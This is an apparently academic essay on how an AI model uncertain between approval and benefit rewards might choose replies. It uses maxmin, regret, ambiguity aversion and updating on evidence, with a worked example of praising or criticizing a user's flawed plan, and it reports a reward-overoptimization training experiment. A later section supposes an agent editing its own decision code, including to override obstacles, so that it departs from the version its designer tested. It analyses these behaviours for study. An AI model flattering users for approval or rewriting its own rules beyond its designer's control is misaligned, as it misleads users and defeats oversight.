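One repair is to compare V_i(π) − V_i(π₀), where π₀ is a fixed *reference policy*. Any constant added to a candidate reward then cancels. With the default as the reference, praise is worth (6, −4), criticism (−4, 5) and the default (0, 0), so the worst-case rule chooses the default even if the designer adds 10 to R2. For reward models, the reference needs a score on each prompt, such as the average score of several responses from the language model before training.

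The result depends heavily on the reference, since the worst-case rule chooses whichever of praise or criticism is the reference. The reference scores 0 under every candidate, so another policy can beat it only by being better under all of them. The agent therefore behaves much like Bewley's agent with inertia, with the reference as its status quo. This repair works well if the designer has a safe reference policy and wants the agent to depart from it only when every candidate favors the change. It doesn't make the units comparable, and when several policies improve on the reference, the units can still affect which one the agent chooses.

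*Normalizing the range* sets both the zero and the unit of each candidate's scale by giving its worst option the value 0 and its best option the value 1. Praise becomes (1, 0), criticism (0, 1) and the default about (0.4, 0.44). An averaging agent with equal weights is then indifferent between praise and criticism. If the designer instead subtracts each candidate's mean over the three options and divides by the standard deviation, the averages are 0.060 for praise and 0.066 for criticism, so the agent criticizes the plan, whereas it chose praise on the original figures. The worst-case agent chooses the default each time.

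Gajdos and Kandil derive range normalization from axioms about an observer who must rank policies for a society without knowing which member they will be. Under these axioms, the observer normalizes each person's utility to run from 0 to 1, then takes a weighted average of the lowest utility and the mean utility. Under this rule, the assistant chooses the default if the weight on the lowest utility is above about 0.16.

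The normalization comes from their boundedness axiom, under which the observer regards the distance from worst to best as the same for everyone. For candidate rewards, this means that the stakes are the same whether the true reward is approval or benefit. Sometimes that is clearly false. If all the available replies were almost equally beneficial, normalization would stretch the tiny differences in benefit until they counted as much as the difference between delighting and offending the user. The encyclopedia raises a related objection about people, that it is not obviously fair to treat someone content with cheap food as no better off than someone satisfied only by caviar.

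Normalization also depends on which options set the range. Suppose the assistant had another option, E, which is to warn the user's lender about the flaw and is worth (−5, 16). After normalization over all four options, the worst-case value of the default falls from 0.4 to 0.25, while that of criticism rises from 0 to 0.33. The assistant switches from the default to criticism, although it doesn't choose E. Taking the range over every conceivable reply would prevent such switches, but then the strangest replies would set the scale.

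*Cautious expected utility*, the 2015 model by Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, avoids comparing utilities directly. For a lottery p over amounts of money and a set of utility functions v_i, it finds the sure amount that is as good as the lottery according to each function, and then takes the lowest:

min_i v_i⁻¹(E_p[v_i]).

These sure amounts are called *certainty equivalents*. Changing the zero or unit of v_i affects the values of the lottery and the sure amount in the same way, so the certainty equivalent stays the same. The amounts are comparable because they are all sums of money, and every function in the set assigns a higher value to more money.

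An assistant needs something to serve as money. Suppose the unit is an hour with a human adviser, given free to the user, which adds one point of approval and one of benefit, starting from (0, 0). The default is then as good as 4 hours under both candidates. A gentler criticism worth (6, 3) is as good as 6 hours under one candidate and 3 under the other, so its lowest equivalent is 3 and the agent prefers the default. Now suppose the unit is an entertaining business article, which adds one point of approval but only half a point of benefit. The gentler criticism is as good as 6 articles under either candidate, while the default is as good as 4 or 8, so its lowest equivalent is 4 and the agent prefers the criticism. The designer must therefore choose a unit instead of deciding how approval compares with benefit. That choice may be easier if every candidate values some common resource, but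 it still has more than one reasonable answer.

### Minimax regret

*Minimax regret*, a criterion that Savage proposed, keeps an element of caution but ignores added constants. The regret of a policy under a candidate is the gap between its value and the best value attainable under that candidate:

regret_i(π) = max_β V_i(β) − V_i(π),

where β ranges over the available policies. The agent chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommend the rule for elected officials, who may have to justify their decisions afterwards, and note that policy analysts at RAND have used it a lot.

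| Option | Values | Regret under R1 | Regret under R2 | Largest regret | Largest regret with E available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 0 | 9 | 9 | 16 |
| B | (0, 9) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| D | (4, 4) | 6 | 5 | 6 | 12 |
| E | (−5, 16) | | | | 15 |

With the original three options, the agent chooses the default unless it can randomize. Adding 10 to every R2 value raises the best value and the policy's value equally, so every regret stays the same. A designer needs this property if her reward models have arbitrary baselines. She also doesn't have to pick a reference policy, because each candidate's best policy serves as its baseline. Splitting benefit into two candidates with the same values makes no difference either.

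Comparing regrets across candidate rewards requires the rewards to share a scale. Doubling R2 makes the largest regret 18 for praise and 10 for both criticism and the default, so an agent that minimises its largest regret no longer has a reason to prefer the default to criticism.

D'Aspremont and Gevers proved that any rule other than averaging that ignores added constants must violate one of their other conditions. Minimax regret violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. For example, adding option E raises the best attainable benefit from 9 to 16 and doubles the default's largest regret to 12. The agent then switches from the default to criticism, even though it rejects E, which has a regret of 15.

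Someone who cares about missed opportunities can defend the switch, since the default forgoes more benefit than it seemed to before E was considered. But a person or another system could steer the agent by suggesting options it will never choose. An assistant also has an enormous number of possible replies, so the regrets it calculates depend on how thoroughly it has searched for the best reply under each candidate reward.

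Minimax regret is not always more cautious than averaging, nor always less cautious than maxmin. If a new candidate assigns 1,000 to praise, 0 to criticism and 4 to the default, the largest regrets are 9 for praise, 1,000 for criticism and 996 for the default. The agent now praises the plan, so a candidate with very large values can determine its choice, as under Hurwicz's criterion. Maxmin has the opposite weakness. A candidate that assigns every option a very low value sets every option's minimum, even if those values hardly differ, while minimax regret gives such a candidate little influence.

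### Regret in language-model training

Wang and colleagues applied minimax regret to training a language model on a learned reward. Their method starts from one reward model rather than a list of candidates, and treats as plausible every reward whose average lies within a distance δ of that model's scores. They measure the distance between reward distributions with the Wasserstein metric, which is based on how far one must move probability to turn one distribution into another. In the version they use for training, this means that for each prompt, the changes to the scores of all possible responses can add up to at most δ. They then train the policy to minimize its largest regret over all the plausible rewards.

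Suppose three responses have scores of 5, 4.5 and 4, and δ = 1. Under the worst-case value rule, an imaginary opponent lowers the score of whichever response the policy uses most, so the best policy uses the top two equally often. Under the regret rule, the opponent instead raises the score of a response the policy rarely uses. To guard against this, the policy gives the second response a probability of 0.25 and the first 0.75. The regret rule therefore makes more use of the reward model's ranking. When δ is close to zero, it always picks the top response, and as δ grows, it approaches choosing all responses equally often.

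Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks the responses correctly, the regret policy has at least as high a true value as the worst-case value policy. But with a correct ranking, the agent should simply use the top response, so the theorem only covers cases where hedging is unnecessary. It doesn't show that the regret policy protects better when the ranking is wrong.

Their training method adds a bonus to GRPO for responses with high scores and low probability. The preferred version spreads the bonus over several sampled responses and raises δ as the model moves away from its starting behaviour. They trained a language model with about 0.5 billion parameters and scored it with a separate, larger reward model, which they call the gold model. The reward model used for training agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of 5,000 pairs of responses. The table gives each method's highest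 gold score, measured as an improvement over the starting model and averaged over five runs.

| Method | Peak gold score | Training reward at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, spread bonus and changing δ | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO without a robust correction | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| Regret, bonus for one response | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 |

Worst-case value did worse than making no correction, which supports the complaint that it is too pessimistic. The evidence for regret is more mixed, since the simpler regret method also did worse than plain GRPO. The researchers tuned the better version over a grid of settings, using the gold model's validation scores, while the worst-case method had a fixed δ. Some of the gap between 1.43 and 0.79 may therefore come from tuning and from the changing δ. The gold model is not a human judge, and a developer without a gold model would not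 know when to stop training at the peak. When the researchers used a training reward that agreed with the gold model 95.2% of the time, the methods' results were closer together.

The experiment doesn't test whether regret solves the problem of arbitrary baselines, because every plausible reward in it is a small change to one learned score, measured in that score's units. Adding a constant to the score would not change what either robust rule chooses. A developer with separate models of approval and benefit could use regret to remove each model's constant, but would still have to decide how many points of approval are worth one point of benefit.

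## What happens when evidence arrives

Suppose the assistant sees a signal about the true reward before it replies to the user whose proposal is flawed. The signal is either "approval" or "benefit", and it is right 90% of the time whichever reward is true. The assistant could follow the signal, praising the proposal after "approval" and criticizing it after "benefit". If approval is the true reward, this plan earns 10 nine times in ten, for an expected reward of 9. If benefit is the true reward, the expected reward is 8.1. Following the signal therefore guarantees an expected reward of at least 8.1 under every weighting, about twice what the default offers, and a maxmin agent that cannot randomize will choose it.

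Then the signal arrives and names approval. The usual way to update a set of weights is *prior-by-prior updating*, which applies Bayes' rule separately to every weighting in the set. A weight w on approval becomes

0.9w / (0.9w + 0.1(1 − w)).

An initial weight of 0.5 rises to 0.9, but 0 stays at 0 and 1 stays at 1. An agent that began with every weighting therefore still has all of them. Praise is still worth 0 at worst, so the agent gives the default answer and gets 4. It does the same if the signal indicates benefit. A more accurate signal or a hundred independent signals wouldn't help, because no amount of evidence changes a weight of exactly 0.

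The agent still carries out the plan if the set leaves out extreme weights. Suppose the weight on approval starts between 0.1 and 0.9. After the signal "approval", that weight is at least 0.5, so praise guarantees 5. After "benefit", the weight on benefit is at least 0.5, so criticism guarantees 4.5, and both guarantees beat the default. For this signal, a minimum starting weight of about 0.082 on each candidate would be enough. A weaker signal needs a higher minimum. If the signal is right only 60% of the time, following it still guarantees 5.4 as calculated before the signal arrives, but the agent carries out the plan only if each candidate starts with a weight of at least about 0.35.

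### Why something has to give

Ellsberg's urn of 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones shows that the trouble goes deeper than extreme weights. People commonly bet on red over black when yellow pays nothing, and on black over red when yellow pays $100 either way. Now suppose that someone draws the ball and announces whether it is yellow before the chooser has to name red or black. The ball is not yellow. Two principles apply:

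- *Dynamic consistency*: after evidence arrives, the agent still wants to carry out the plan that was best beforehand. It should therefore bet on red if yellow would have paid nothing, and on black if yellow would have paid $100.
- *Consequentialism*: yellow can no longer occur, so what it would have paid is irrelevant, and the agent should bet on the same colour in both cases.

Nobody can make Ellsberg's choices and obey both consequentialism and dynamic consistency. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, treats this as a choice of any two from consequentialism, dynamic consistency and unrestricted attitudes to ambiguity. He calls the result a folk theorem, since specialists had known versions of it for years. An expected-utility agent satisfies both principles because it follows Savage's sure-thing principle and updates by Bayes' rule.

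### Enlarging the set

Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, kept both principles and asked which maxmin agents could satisfy them. Their answer is an agent with a *rectangular set* that updates prior by prior. Suppose the evidence will be one of two signals, a or b. Take the chances of the signals from any member m of the set, the beliefs after a from any member p, and the beliefs after b from any member p′. The set is rectangular if it always contains the combination

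m(a) · p(· | a) + m(b) · p′(· | b).

An agent with such a set can work backwards from its last decision, taking the worst case at each step, and arrive at the plan it would have chosen at the start.

Rectangularity is natural when every step brings a new unknown. Epstein and Schneider give the example of a quantity that moves up or down by one unit each period. The chance of a rise is known only to lie in some interval around one half, and its value in one period doesn't constrain its value in the next. Any other set can be made rectangular by adding the missing combinations.

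Suppose the assistant's set includes every weighting. After the signal "approval", some member of the set assigns probability 1 to benefit being the true reward, and after "benefit", some member assigns probability 1 to approval. Adding the missing combinations pairs these two beliefs, which gives a signal that is always wrong. The guarantee from following the signal then falls from 8.1 to 0, and the assistant plans from the start to give the default answer. This makes it consistent, but only by discarding the one thing it knew about the signal, its accuracy. With weights from 0.1 to 0.9, the guarantee falls only from 8.19 to 4.59, and the assistant still follows the signal.

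The same repair, enlarging the set of probability laws, also undoes Ellsberg's choices. Suppose the chance of black lies between 1/6 and 1/2. A bet on black or yellow then wins with a chance of exactly 2/3, and a bet on red or yellow with a chance of at least 1/2. After the enlargement, the guaranteed chance falls to 4/9 for black or yellow and stays at 1/2 for red or yellow, so the agent switches to red or yellow. Epstein and Schneider accept this and conclude that ambiguity makes dynamic consistency problematic in some settings. They also distinguish the probability laws an agent considers possible from the set that represents its preferences, which includes the effects of reasoning backwards. So an agent with the enlarged set need not believe that the signal might always be wrong. But then the designer can no longer treat the agent's worst-case figure as what the policy guarantees.

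The enlarged set also depends on what the agent will learn and in what order, so a designer would need to know both in advance. For example, a set that is rectangular when the agent will learn whether the ball is yellow may not be rectangular when it will learn whether the ball is red. The enlargement makes most sense if a different reward could be true after each signal, which is also when the output-by-output minimum gives the right guarantee. If the reward is fixed, the true reward cannot vary with the signal, so the enlargement guards against an impossible case.

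### Letting the plan shape the update

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, gave up consequentialism instead. Their agent applies Bayes' rule to only some of its distributions, and which ones it uses depends on the plan it chose and the alternatives it had.

In one version of the rule, as Siniscalchi summarizes it, the assistant first finds the initial weights under which following the signal was the best plan. These run from about 0.09 to 0.89 on approval. It then finds the lowest value that the planned reply could now have under any of these weights. Finally, it updates every initial weighting that gives the planned reply at least that value and drops the rest. After "approval", the lowest value is 4.74, which is the value of praise when the initial weight on approval was 0.09. The assistant therefore discards initial weights on approval below 0.09,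 and it chooses praise over the default because praise guarantees 4.74. After "benefit", it discards weights above 0.89 instead, and criticism also guarantees 4.74.

The agent's beliefs after the evidence therefore depend on what it planned to do. If the two bets in the urn problem are the only options, the agent can avoid this by always judging red and black equally likely after "not yellow", which gives it no reason to abandon either plan. Hanany and Klibanoff show that this fails once the agent has a third option. In a version of their example adapted to the 90-ball urn, this option pays 19/36 of the prize whether the ball is red or black. The agent must now give red a probability of at least 19/36 to keep betting on red, and at most 17/36 to keep betting on black, so no single update supports both plans.

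*Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed for AI agents that cannot model their whole environment, reaches the same result without discarding any weights. For each weighting, the agent carries forward the value it would have collected on the branches it did not reach. Suppose the signal names approval. If it had named benefit, the agent would have criticized, which is worth 9 under benefit and nothing under approval. For a weight w on approval, that branch contributes 0.9 × 9 × (1 − w), or 8.1(1 − w). An option with values V_1 and V_2 therefore scores

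0.9w · V_1 + 0.1(1 − w) · V_2 + 8.1(1 − w),

and the agent takes the lowest score over w. (The full update also rescales the scores, which doesn't affect their order.)

| Option after "approval" | Score if w = 0 | Score if w = 1 | Lowest score | Lowest value after prior-by-prior updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (praise) | 8.1 | 9 | 8.1 | 0 |
| B (criticism) | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D (default) | 8.5 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4 |

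The agent chooses praise, whose lowest score is 8.1, the same value the whole plan guaranteed before the signal. After "benefit", the lowest scores are 8.1 for criticism and 3.6 for the default. The agent keeps to its plan because each score is the value of a complete plan with one reply filled in, so it is still comparing complete plans, as it did before the signal.

The drawback is that the agent's reply depends on branches that did not occur. Suppose a filter would have stopped the assistant from criticizing, so that its best reply to "benefit" was the default. The value carried forward is then 0.4w + 3.6(1 − w). After "approval", praise scores 3.6 at worst and the default scores 4, so the assistant gives the default, although nothing about this branch has changed. The agent must also work out its whole plan before it starts. If it instead assumes that it would have given the default after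 "benefit", the default looks best after "approval" as well, and the agent can end up with the worse of two self-consistent plans.

### Committing, or planning around later choices

A designer can also remove the later choice. If she computes the complete policy before deployment and the system only looks up its replies, the system cannot reconsider. A maxmin agent that expected to reconsider would give up as much as 4.1 points for such a commitment, the difference between 8.1 and 4. But the designer has to anticipate every signal that matters, and a system that plans afresh for each request does not get this benefit.

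In the 1950s, the economist Robert Strotz recommended that an agent that cannot commit to a plan predict its own later choices and pick the best plan among those it will actually follow. The assistant with every weighting foresees that it will give the default answer after either signal. The signal therefore has no value to it, and it prefers an immediate answer worth 4.1 under both rewards to waiting. An agent that failed to predict its own choices might give up one point for the signal, intending to follow it, and then give the default answer anyway. It would end with 3 under both rewards, when it could have had 4 by giving the default answer without the signal.

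### Sunk costs and refused information

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that behaviour of this kind discredits ambiguity aversion itself. They borrow Gilboa and Schmeidler's test of rationality, which is whether someone would regret a choice after hearing it analysed. They think people who find Ellsberg's choices sensible would be embarrassed to learn where those choices lead when decisions are made in sequence.

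One of their examples concerns sunk costs, and it can be restated using the 90-ball urn. Suppose every winning bet pays 10, and the agent can first pay a fee to receive 10 if the ball is yellow. If the ball is not yellow, the agent then bets on red or black. Suppose also that the agent uses maxmin, considers every split of black and yellow possible, and keeps to its plans. When the fee is 3, it pays and plans to bet on black, which guarantees an expected payoff of 6.67 − 3 = 3.67. When the fee is 4, it declines and plans to bet on red, which guarantees an expected payoff of 3.33. Once the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, it has the same bets and information in both cases, but it bets on black if it paid the fee and red if it didn't, even though it cannot recover the fee.

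The label is a little unfair, since the agent responds to the payment on yellow that the fee bought. A fee that bought nothing would not change which colour a maxmin agent chose. But once the agent knows the ball is not yellow, that payment is as irrecoverable as the fee, so the complaint stands for anyone who accepts consequentialism.

In another example, the agent will receive $100 if the ball is yellow and must otherwise bet on red or black. If it bets now, black guarantees an expected $66.67. If it first learns that the ball is not yellow and updates prior by prior, the chance of red lies between 1/3 and 1 and the chance of black between 0 and 2/3, so it will bet on red. Judged by its current priors, that plan guarantees only an expected $33.33. An agent that foresees this will refuse free information about whether the ball is yellow, and would even pay to avoid it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein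 find this especially odd because the usual excuse for ambiguity aversion is a shortage of reliable information.

They also object to the other proposed solutions. An agent that follows Hanany and Klibanoff's rule adjusts its beliefs to fit its plan, when it should adjust them only to fit the facts, and the rule offers no guidance beyond sticking to the plan. Epstein and Schneider avoid the difficulty only by excluding the kinds of evidence that cause it. In the urn with every split allowed, the set is rectangular if the agent will learn whether the ball is red, but not if it will learn whether the ball is yellow, and a theory of rational choice should cover both cases.

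Siniscalchi replies that the agent in the second example refuses information because it cannot commit to a plan, not because it dislikes information. After learning the colour, the agent will choose according to its later preferences, which differ from its present ones. If it could commit, information could never hurt, because the agent could plan to ignore it. The assistant's signal fits this account, since it is worth 4.1 points with commitment and nothing without it.

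He is less comfortable with giving up consequentialism, and he agrees that it is irrational for an agent to fail to predict its own choices, since this can leave it worse off in every state. But he regards the other criticisms as matters of taste. An agent that has reconsidered its preferences and still holds them passes the test of embarrassment, even if its critics would be embarrassed to hold them.

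This reply shows that ambiguity-averse agents aren't incoherent, but it doesn't help a designer much. The designer wants to know whether the assistant will get 8.1 or 4, not whether it should feel embarrassed. An assistant that plans around its later choices gets 4.

### Which evidence the agent expects

Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, argues that the conflict rests on a mistake about what consistency requires. An agent plans for the situations she expects to face. The urn argument depends on her expecting to hear whether the ball is yellow and nothing more. If she thinks she may also hear nothing at all, her present choice covers several later situations. She may prefer one colour after hearing "not yellow" and the other after hearing nothing, so whichever she prefers now matches one of those later preferences. Hill constructs beliefs under which she makes Ellsberg's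 choices, ignores unreachable branches, and satisfies his version of dynamic consistency.

If she does know exactly what she will learn, his version forces her set to be rectangular, so she cannot make Ellsberg's choices to begin with. He takes this as a new justification for rectangular sets. An analyst who finds that someone's set is not rectangular should suspect that the person expects different evidence from what the analyst has modeled.

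He treats information similarly. Choosing to learn something can change the agent's present beliefs, because it changes what the agent expects to believe later. He proves that a consistent maxmin agent turns down information only if accepting it would compromise other information it expected to get. An investor waiting to hear whether a drug's performance was regular might refuse a report on whether it was bad if that report would replace the one she expected, but never if she would get both.

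This is a good defence of people whose expectations an economist has misread, but it is weaker for an assistant whose designer has specified the signal. Hill's condition also compares only options whose value does not depend on the signal. The assistant with every weighting satisfies the condition because it ranks praise, criticism and the default the same way before and after either signal, yet it still abandons a plan worth 8.1 for one worth 4.

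### When to ignore the evidence

In *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2014) explain the inconsistency with two games against an imaginary bookie who wants the agent to lose. In one, the bookie picks a distribution from the set before the signal arrives. In the other, he picks it after seeing the signal. The worst-case plan made beforehand is right for the first game, and prior-by-prior updating followed by a new worst-case choice is right for the second. An agent that plans for one game and then plays the other will seem to change its mind. If the set is rectangular, the bookie gains nothing by waiting, so updating and choosing again gives a plan that was also best beforehand.

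An agent uncertain which candidate reward is true has a strong reason to keep its plan when a signal arrives. The user already wanted either approval or benefit, and the signal doesn't change which. An assistant that updates prior by prior and retreats to the default repeats Paranoid Perry's mistake at a later stage, by acting as though someone could read the signal and then choose the true reward to work against it.

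Sometimes, though, the best plan is to ignore the evidence. Suppose the weights are known to be equal, perhaps from a large survey, but the signal's accuracy is completely unknown. It might always be right, always be wrong, or be unrelated to the reward. Praise guarantees 5 if the agent ignores the signal, while following the signal guarantees nothing. But after prior-by-prior updating on either signal, the weight on approval could be anything from 0 to 1, a widening that statisticians call *dilation*. The agent then chooses the default, which gives it 4, and it knows beforehand that it will do so whichever signal it receives. An agent that planned around its later choices would give up some reward to avoid hearing the signal, whereas one that kept its original plan could hear it and praise anyway.

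Grünwald and Halpern give a general condition under which planning to ignore the signal is optimal before it arrives. The condition is that, for every weighting the agent allows, its set of distributions includes one with that weighting under which the signal and the reward are independent. The signal may then be uninformative, so the agent cannot guarantee more with it than without it. The condition fails for the signal with 90% accuracy, because that signal is informative for any weights other than 0 and 1.

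In some problems, the best plan made before the evidence arrives does better than either ignoring the evidence or updating and choosing afresh. One example is the Monty Hall game, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another door to reveal a goat, and the contestant may switch. If there is a small charge for switching, the best plan is still always to switch. But a contestant who ignores what the host did will stay put, and one who updates prior by prior will switch only about half the time. The assistant with every weighting is in a similar position. Its best plan is to follow the 90% signal, but it gives the default whether it ignores the signal or updates on it.

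### Evidence under the other rules

An agent that averages with Bayes' rule always carries out its plan. Agents that use the smooth, multiplier or alpha-maxmin rules often do too, but not always. With the 90% signal, the square-root agent and the multiplier agent with θ = 5 both start from equal weights and carry out their plan to follow the signal. If the signal is right only 60% of the time, both abandon that plan. The table shows the sure value equivalent to each choice. The maxmin and alpha-maxmin agents allow every weighting.

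| Rule | Following the signal, judged beforehand | Praise, judged after "approval" | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 5.7 | 6 | 4 |
| Smooth, square root | 5.7 | 3.6 | 4 |
| Multiplier, θ = 5 | 5.69 | 3.66 | 4 |
| Alpha-maxmin, α = 0.8 | 5.52 | 2 | 4 |
| Maxmin | 5.4 | 0 | 4 |

The smooth and multiplier agents change their minds because they treat the signal's possible errors as ordinary chance only before it arrives. At that point, following the signal is worth 6 if approval is the true reward and 5.4 if benefit is, so the agents see hardly any ambiguity. Once the signal has arrived, whether it is wrong depends on which reward is true. All the remaining uncertainty is then about the reward, and the agents treat it cautiously.

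Both rules become consistent if the caution applies to the signal as well as the reward. A smooth agent that applies the square root to every final result maximizes expected utility. A multiplier agent can penalize departures from its reference probabilities for the signal and the reward together, and keep θ fixed as evidence arrives. Both agents then value following the 60% signal at less than 4 from the start, and never adopt the plan. Economists also use recursive versions of the smooth and variational models, which work backwards from the final decision. Hanany and Klibanoff show that no model of this kind can produce Ellsberg's choices in the urn with an announcement.

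In one version of Hansen and Sargent's robust control, the agent considers every distribution within a fixed divergence of its reference model. As evidence arrives, the agent resets this limit to the divergence that remains under the worst case for its chosen plan. Epstein and Schneider show that this violates full dynamic consistency but keeps a weaker form, which concerns only comparisons with the chosen plan. The agent therefore carries out that plan, though its preferences among the plans it rejected may change.

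Alpha-maxmin can be inconsistent even with a rectangular set. Suppose the chance of "approval" is between 0.2 and 0.8, any weighting of the two rewards is possible after it, and the alternative signal leads to a reply worth 5 under both rewards. With α = 0.59, the agent prefers praise to the default after "approval", by 4.1 to 4. Before the signal, it prefers a plan to give the default after "approval", by 4.45 to 4.28. The preference can reverse because a plan's worst and best cases may involve different chances of "approval", so the two extremes do not combine in the same way before and after the signal.

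Bewley's agent, which leaves its status quo only for an improvement under every weighting, has less trouble here. Following the 90% signal is better than the default under both rewards, so the agent adopts that plan as its new status quo. After "approval", the plan calls for praise, and the agent praises because the default is not better under every weighting. The same rule could also keep the agent in a bad habit.

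### An agent that can rewrite its own rule

Al-Najjar and Weinstein observe that a smoker who throws away his cigarettes is resisting an urge he can't reason away, but an ambiguity-averse agent is free to change the way of thinking it is resisting. They expect a sophisticated agent to notice this and give up ambiguity aversion. Siniscalchi replies that an agent that disliked its conclusions could discard the model behind them, but it may have already reconsidered and kept the same preferences. Discarding a model is partly a figure of speech for a person, but a software agent might be able to do it literally by editing the code that makes its decisions.

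Suppose the maxmin assistant with every weighting can change its own rules before the signal arrives. It predicts that prior-by-prior updating will leave it with 4, while any rule that carries out the plan guarantees 8.1. Because it judges changes by their worst case, it should replace its updating rule but has no reason to give up its caution. The infra-Bayesian update would suit it well because that update preserves every plan the assistant now considers best, including plans for signals it has not thought about individually. After the signal, the changed assistant still scores praise at 8.1 and the default at 3.6, so it has no reason to reverse the change.

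Once the agent has received the signal and updated prior by prior, it prefers the default, and it would rewrite itself to choose the default if anything stood in the way. An agent that edits itself will keep the plans it has at that time, but it will still use prior-by-prior updating for evidence that arrived before the edit. Two agents with the same original rule and the same evidence could therefore permanently behave differently, only because one gained access to its own code earlier.

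Adopting a single set of weights would also solve the assistant's immediate problem, since any fixed weight on approval between about 0.09 and 0.89 makes following the signal the best plan. Grünwald and Halpern prove more generally that when the agent may randomize, the maxmin plan for a given problem also maximizes expected utility under some worst-case mixture of the distributions in the set, but this mixture varies with the problem. An agent that permanently fixed one set of weights would meet its present standard on the problem it had in mind but could fall short on the next one. A maxmin agent that expects varied problems therefore has reason to keep its set of distributions and change only how it updates.

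The assistant with the enlarged, rectangular set would leave its code alone, because it values following the signal at 0 and the default at 4 both before and after the signal. An agent that gets 8.1 and an agent that gets 4 can both prefer to keep their own rules, so a designer can't use stability under self-editing to decide which agent to build. She does have a reason not to rely on prior-by-prior updating with a set that isn't rectangular. An agent able to change that rule would often want to, and the system she ends up with would then differ from the one she tested.

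## Whether randomizing is a real hedge

In Ellsberg's problem, many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mix of the two colors. In 1961 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa replied that they could toss a fair coin and bet on red from the unknown urn after heads and black after tails. Whichever color is drawn, the chance of having bet on it is one half, so there is no reason to pay extra for the known urn.

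A similar argument applies to the 90-ball urn, where people commonly prefer bet I (red) to bet II (black) and bet IV (black or yellow) to bet III (red or yellow). Tossing a coin to choose between I and IV gives every colour a one-half chance of winning, and so does tossing a coin to choose between II and III. The two tosses are therefore equivalent, even though the first leads to the preferred bet whichever way the coin lands.

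The assistant can also randomize. If it praises the flawed plan (A) with probability 9/19 and criticizes it (B) otherwise, the expected value is 10 × 9/19 if approval is the true reward and 9 × 10/19 if benefit is. Both equal 90/19, or about 4.74, which beats the default (D) at 4. Even a fair coin beats the default under both rewards, with an expected value of 5 under approval and 4.5 under benefit. The table shows what several rules choose when the agent may randomize. The maxmin agent allows every weighting of the two rewards, and the smooth, multiplier and averaging agents start from equal weights.

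| Rule | Choice without randomizing | Best chance of praise | Result of randomizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | D, worth 4 | 9/19 | worth 4.74 |
| Smooth, square root | D, worth 4 | 10/19 | worth 4.75 |
| Multiplier, θ = 5 | D, worth 4 | about 0.50 | worth 4.74 |
| Minimax regret | D, largest regret 6 | 10/19 | largest regret 4.74 |
| Averaging | A, worth 5 | 1 | no gain |

### The least favourable weighting

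As Grünwald and Halpern showed, the maxmin agent's best mix is also a best choice for an agent that averages with one particular weighting. To see why, let σ be a mixed policy, which picks among the available policies at random, and let V_i(σ) be its expected value under candidate i. The weighted average of these values is linear in the probabilities that make up σ and linear in the weights. With finitely many policies and a closed, convex set C of weightings, von Neumann's minimax theorem then gives

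max_σ min_{w∈C} Σ_i w_i V_i(σ) = min_{w∈C} max_σ Σ_i w_i V_i(σ).

Let v be this common value, σ* a mixed policy that achieves the maximum on the left, and w* a weighting that achieves the minimum on the right. Then σ* averages at least v under every weighting in C, including w*. Since no policy averages more than v under w*, σ* averages exactly v there and is optimal under w*.

In the example, the least favourable weighting, w*, puts 9/19 on approval. At that weight, praise and criticism are both worth 90/19, and at any other weight, one of them is worth more. The same mix is best for every set of weights that contains 9/19, including the ranges from 0.3 to 0.7 and from 0.45 to 0.55.

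An averaging agent with a weight of 9/19 on approval is indifferent between praise, criticism and every mixture of the two, so it could choose the mix but has no reason to prefer it. If the weight were slightly higher, the agent would always praise.

### Wald's theorem and the Bayesian in disguise

Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, proved more generally that, under weak conditions, for any statistical procedure there is a Bayesian one that does at least as well whatever the truth is. Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, concluded that someone who follows Wald's approach may have preferences that conflict with expected utility but will always choose as if maximizing it, even if they use the worst-case rule.

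The argument is simplest with finitely many states. Greinecker and Kuzmics (2022), in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, base it on a lemma that David Pearce published in 1984. The lemma is that if an option is not best under any weighting of the states, some random mixture of the other options is strictly better in every state. Agents following the maxmin, smooth or variational rules never choose an option when another available one is better in every state. So if they can choose mixtures, they never choose anything that every Bayesian would reject.

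The default fits this pattern, since it is not E-admissible and a coin toss beats it. If the default were worth at least 90/19 under both rewards, no mixture would beat it and some Bayesians would choose it.

Greinecker and Kuzmics show that an agent may not need a coin to randomize. Suppose an investor can buy or short-sell one unit of an asset that will turn out to be worth either −1 or 1, and the price gives no clue which. A maxmin investor with no idea of the odds who sees a price between −1 and 1 will not trade. But suppose she must place her order before she sees the price, and she thinks every price in that range is equally likely. The price then randomizes her trade if she orders to buy below 0 and sell above 0. This order earns 0.5 on average whichever value the asset has, while never trading earns nothing. An assistant could likewise choose between praise and criticism according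 to whether a request has an odd number of characters, provided that this is unrelated to the true reward.

Ambiguity aversion can still make a difference when we compare several decisions. Suppose the assistant uses the pure worst-case rule, and a filter sometimes blocks criticism and sometimes blocks praise. When only praise and the default are available, the assistant chooses the default, as would a Bayesian whose weight on approval is at most 0.4. When only criticism and the default are available, it again chooses the default, but a Bayesian would do the same only if its weight on approval were at least 5/9. No Bayesian with fixed weights would therefore make both choices.

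An agent that plans for both situations together would avoid this pattern. If the two are equally likely, always taking the bold option is worth (5, 4.5), compared with (4, 4) for always taking the default, so Kuzmics's argument applies again to the whole plan. The remaining disagreement is that a Bayesian must fix the weights before looking at the options, whereas the weights that rationalize a maxmin agent's choice come from the options. This matters to a designer who has no grounds for choosing weights in advance.

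### Whether the reward is settled before the coin lands

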